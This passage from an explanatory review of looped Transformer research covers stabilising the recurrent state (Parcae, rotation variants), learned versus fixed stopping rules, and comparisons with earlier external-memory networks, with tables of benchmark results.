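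The second step was to make it impossible for A to cause such growth. In Parcae, A multiplies each entry of the state by its own factor, exp(−Δ·exp(a)), where training adjusts a and the positive step size Δ. The exponent is negative for any value of a, so the factor always lies between 0 and 1. With Δ = 0.1, values of −3, 0 and 3 for a give factors of 0.995, 0.905 and 0.134.

Two further changes reduced sudden jumps in the loss. Prairie and colleagues drew a separate random number of loops for each text in a batch, instead of one number for all of them, and rescaled the input vectors to a standard size before they entered the loop. To limit computation, backpropagation covered only about half the average number of loops. The table shows the validation loss of a model with 140 million weights as the researchers added each change:

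| Version | 1 loop at test | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original loop | Diverged | Diverged | Diverged |
| Factors below 1 | 8.99 | 3.15 | 2.97 |
| Plus separate loop counts | 3.38 | 3.01 | 2.98 |
| Plus rescaled input | 3.28 | 2.97 | 2.95 |

The first change made training possible, and the second mainly helped when the model ran for fewer loops than usual. The original loop trained successfully at only the lowest of five learning rates from 0.0002 to 0.001. A version with extra normalisation inside the loop succeeded at the lowest two, and Parcae succeeded at all five.

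With 1.3 billion weights, Parcae scored 28.4 on a collection of language benchmarks, compared with 25.5 for an ordinary Transformer of the same size trained on the same data. A 770-million-weight Parcae scored 25.1, almost as much as the larger Transformer. But repeating layers uses more computation than running an ordinary Transformer with the same number of weights. When Prairie and colleagues held both weights and computation constant, looping usually did worse than training on more text with little computation, and better with the most. Their fitted curves suggest that ten times as much computation is best used for about 2.5 times as many loops and six times as much text.

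Running more loops after training improved Parcae only slightly, with gains levelling off near the average number of loops used in training. Parcae therefore made looping reliable but did not enable open-ended reasoning. Its scaling results also come from fairly small models.

Limiting the factors may reduce expressiveness. Zemtsov, Klepach and colleagues (2026), in *Rotate the Loop*, argue that factors between 0 and 1 can only shrink a signal, and that different rates of shrinking make signals from different loops hard to tell apart. They replaced the factors with rotations that also shrink the state slightly, which keeps the loop stable and preserves the angles between signals. On products of 128 even permutations of five objects, their best version averaged 93% accuracy on the final product over ten seeds, against 77% for Parcae's factors. Both were trained with at most 32 loops and ran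 for 48 in this test. Parcae's version still solved most cases, so the Transformer layers can evidently make up for part of what the simple factors lack.

### Learned stopping against a fixed number of loops

Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, compared four ways of choosing the number of loops. They trained on inputs shorter than 20 symbols and tested on lengths from 20 to 60, with 32 seeds for binary addition and 18 for each of the other tasks. The learned rule draws a stopping time at random during training and uses REINFORCE to favour times that give a low loss. The table gives the average share of completely correct answers when each network stopped by its own rule:

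| Loops in training | Addition | Bracket task | List distinct symbols | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 17.8% | 51.8% | 24.4% | 33.0% |
| Equal to input length | 14.3% | 34.2% | 64.5% | 43.8% |
| Input length, varied at random by up to 5 | 29.6% | 85.4% | 68.8% | 54.4% |
| Learned | 39.2% | 93.2% | 77.5% | 41.3% |

Learned stopping was best on three of the four tasks, but randomly varying the number of loops produced much of the gain by itself. A network that always stops after the same number of loops can come to rely on that number. Training at several nearby depths rewards the network for reaching the answer and keeping it through later loops. Training this way also made results less dependent on the random seed. On addition, the standard deviation between runs, measured at the best loop for each input, was 9.9 points when the number of loops equaled the input length, 5.9 with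 random variation, and 2.7 with learned stopping.

On copying, learned stopping again gave consistent results, with a standard deviation of only 2.7 points, but the method it learned often failed on longer inputs. Networks trained with as many loops as the input length produced the right answer at some loop for 68.7% of inputs, but only 43.8% of their answers were right at the loop where they stopped.

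Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, found that learned stopping can do harm when the same probabilities also weight the training losses. Their networks evaluated expressions with up to ten operations on the integers modulo 23, using at most six loops. In one version, a gate learned the stopping probabilities. In another, the losses at the six loops had fixed weights of 0.30, 0.21, 0.15, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.17. After training, the researchers stopped the second network once its preferred answer led the runner-up by a set margin. The figures are averages over three seeds:

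| Training and stopping | Loops for 95% accuracy | Loops for 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, same loop for every input | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| Fixed weights, confidence margin | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| Learned gate, linear | 2.80 | Not reached |
| Learned gate, small neural network | 3.58 | Not reached |

The learned gates needed more loops than the network trained with fixed weights did when it stopped at a fixed point. To find out why, Popescu and colleagues froze trained networks and fitted new gates to them. The new gates worked well on the network trained with fixed weights but could not improve the network trained jointly with its gate. A gate is therefore expressive enough to decide when to stop, but joint training had produced poor intermediate answers for it to choose from.

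The difference was much smaller in Ouro, a pair of looped language models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights and a trained gate. In 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five and used fewer loops in seven, but it did both in only three. These were single runs, and many of the differences were small. Ouro's running time fell almost in proportion to the number of loops. Cutting the average from 4 loops to 2.65 on one benchmark made the smaller model 1.51 times as fast. In the much smaller arithmetic network, cutting the average from 6 loops to 1.26 made it only 1.36 times as fast, because work outside the loop also took time.

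Kuo and colleagues wanted correct answers on longer inputs and trained each example at one sampled depth, while Popescu and colleagues wanted to save computation on inputs of familiar length and trained on all depths at once. Learned stopping helped on most tasks in the first study but not on the arithmetic task in the second. In both, the choice of loops changed what the network learned as well as how long it ran. Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Depth*, found a large effect of this kind without a stopping rule. Their network had to complete a chessboard by placing the remaining queens so that none attacked another. Training only on the loop whose answer came closest to a valid solution, instead of always on the last loop, raised the share of all solutions the network found from 46% to 91%.

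### How far the comparison with external-memory machines holds

A looped Transformer applies the same weights at every step, as the Neural Turing Machine and the Neural Random-Access Machine do. Its unrolled computation is also very deep, so it has the same risk of exploding gradients. It can learn when to stop. Its success on longer inputs can depend on the random seed.

Among the earlier machines, the Transformer with repeated layers most resembles the Neural GPU. Both update every position at once, but the Neural GPU passes information only between neighbours, while attention lets any position look up another by its content. Each position in the Transformer can still write only to its own vector, and there is no separate table where a controller can store a result in a chosen cell and leave it untouched until needed. The same vectors have to hold intermediate results and take part in every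 later update, which may be why the networks of Zhou and colleagues had to learn retention separately. Some designs add storage. Le and colleagues describe MeSH, a looped Transformer with a memory buffer that it can update between loops.

Language training also changes how researchers measure success. An addition network is either right or wrong at every length, but text prediction has no single correct algorithm, so researchers measure average prediction error and benchmark scores. A model can do better on one measure and worse on the other. Le and colleagues cite a comparison in which a 12-layer block applied twice scored 34.3 on mathematical word problems, while a Transformer with 24 different layers scored 29.3. But the looped model was worse at predicting text, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 7.90 against 7.40.
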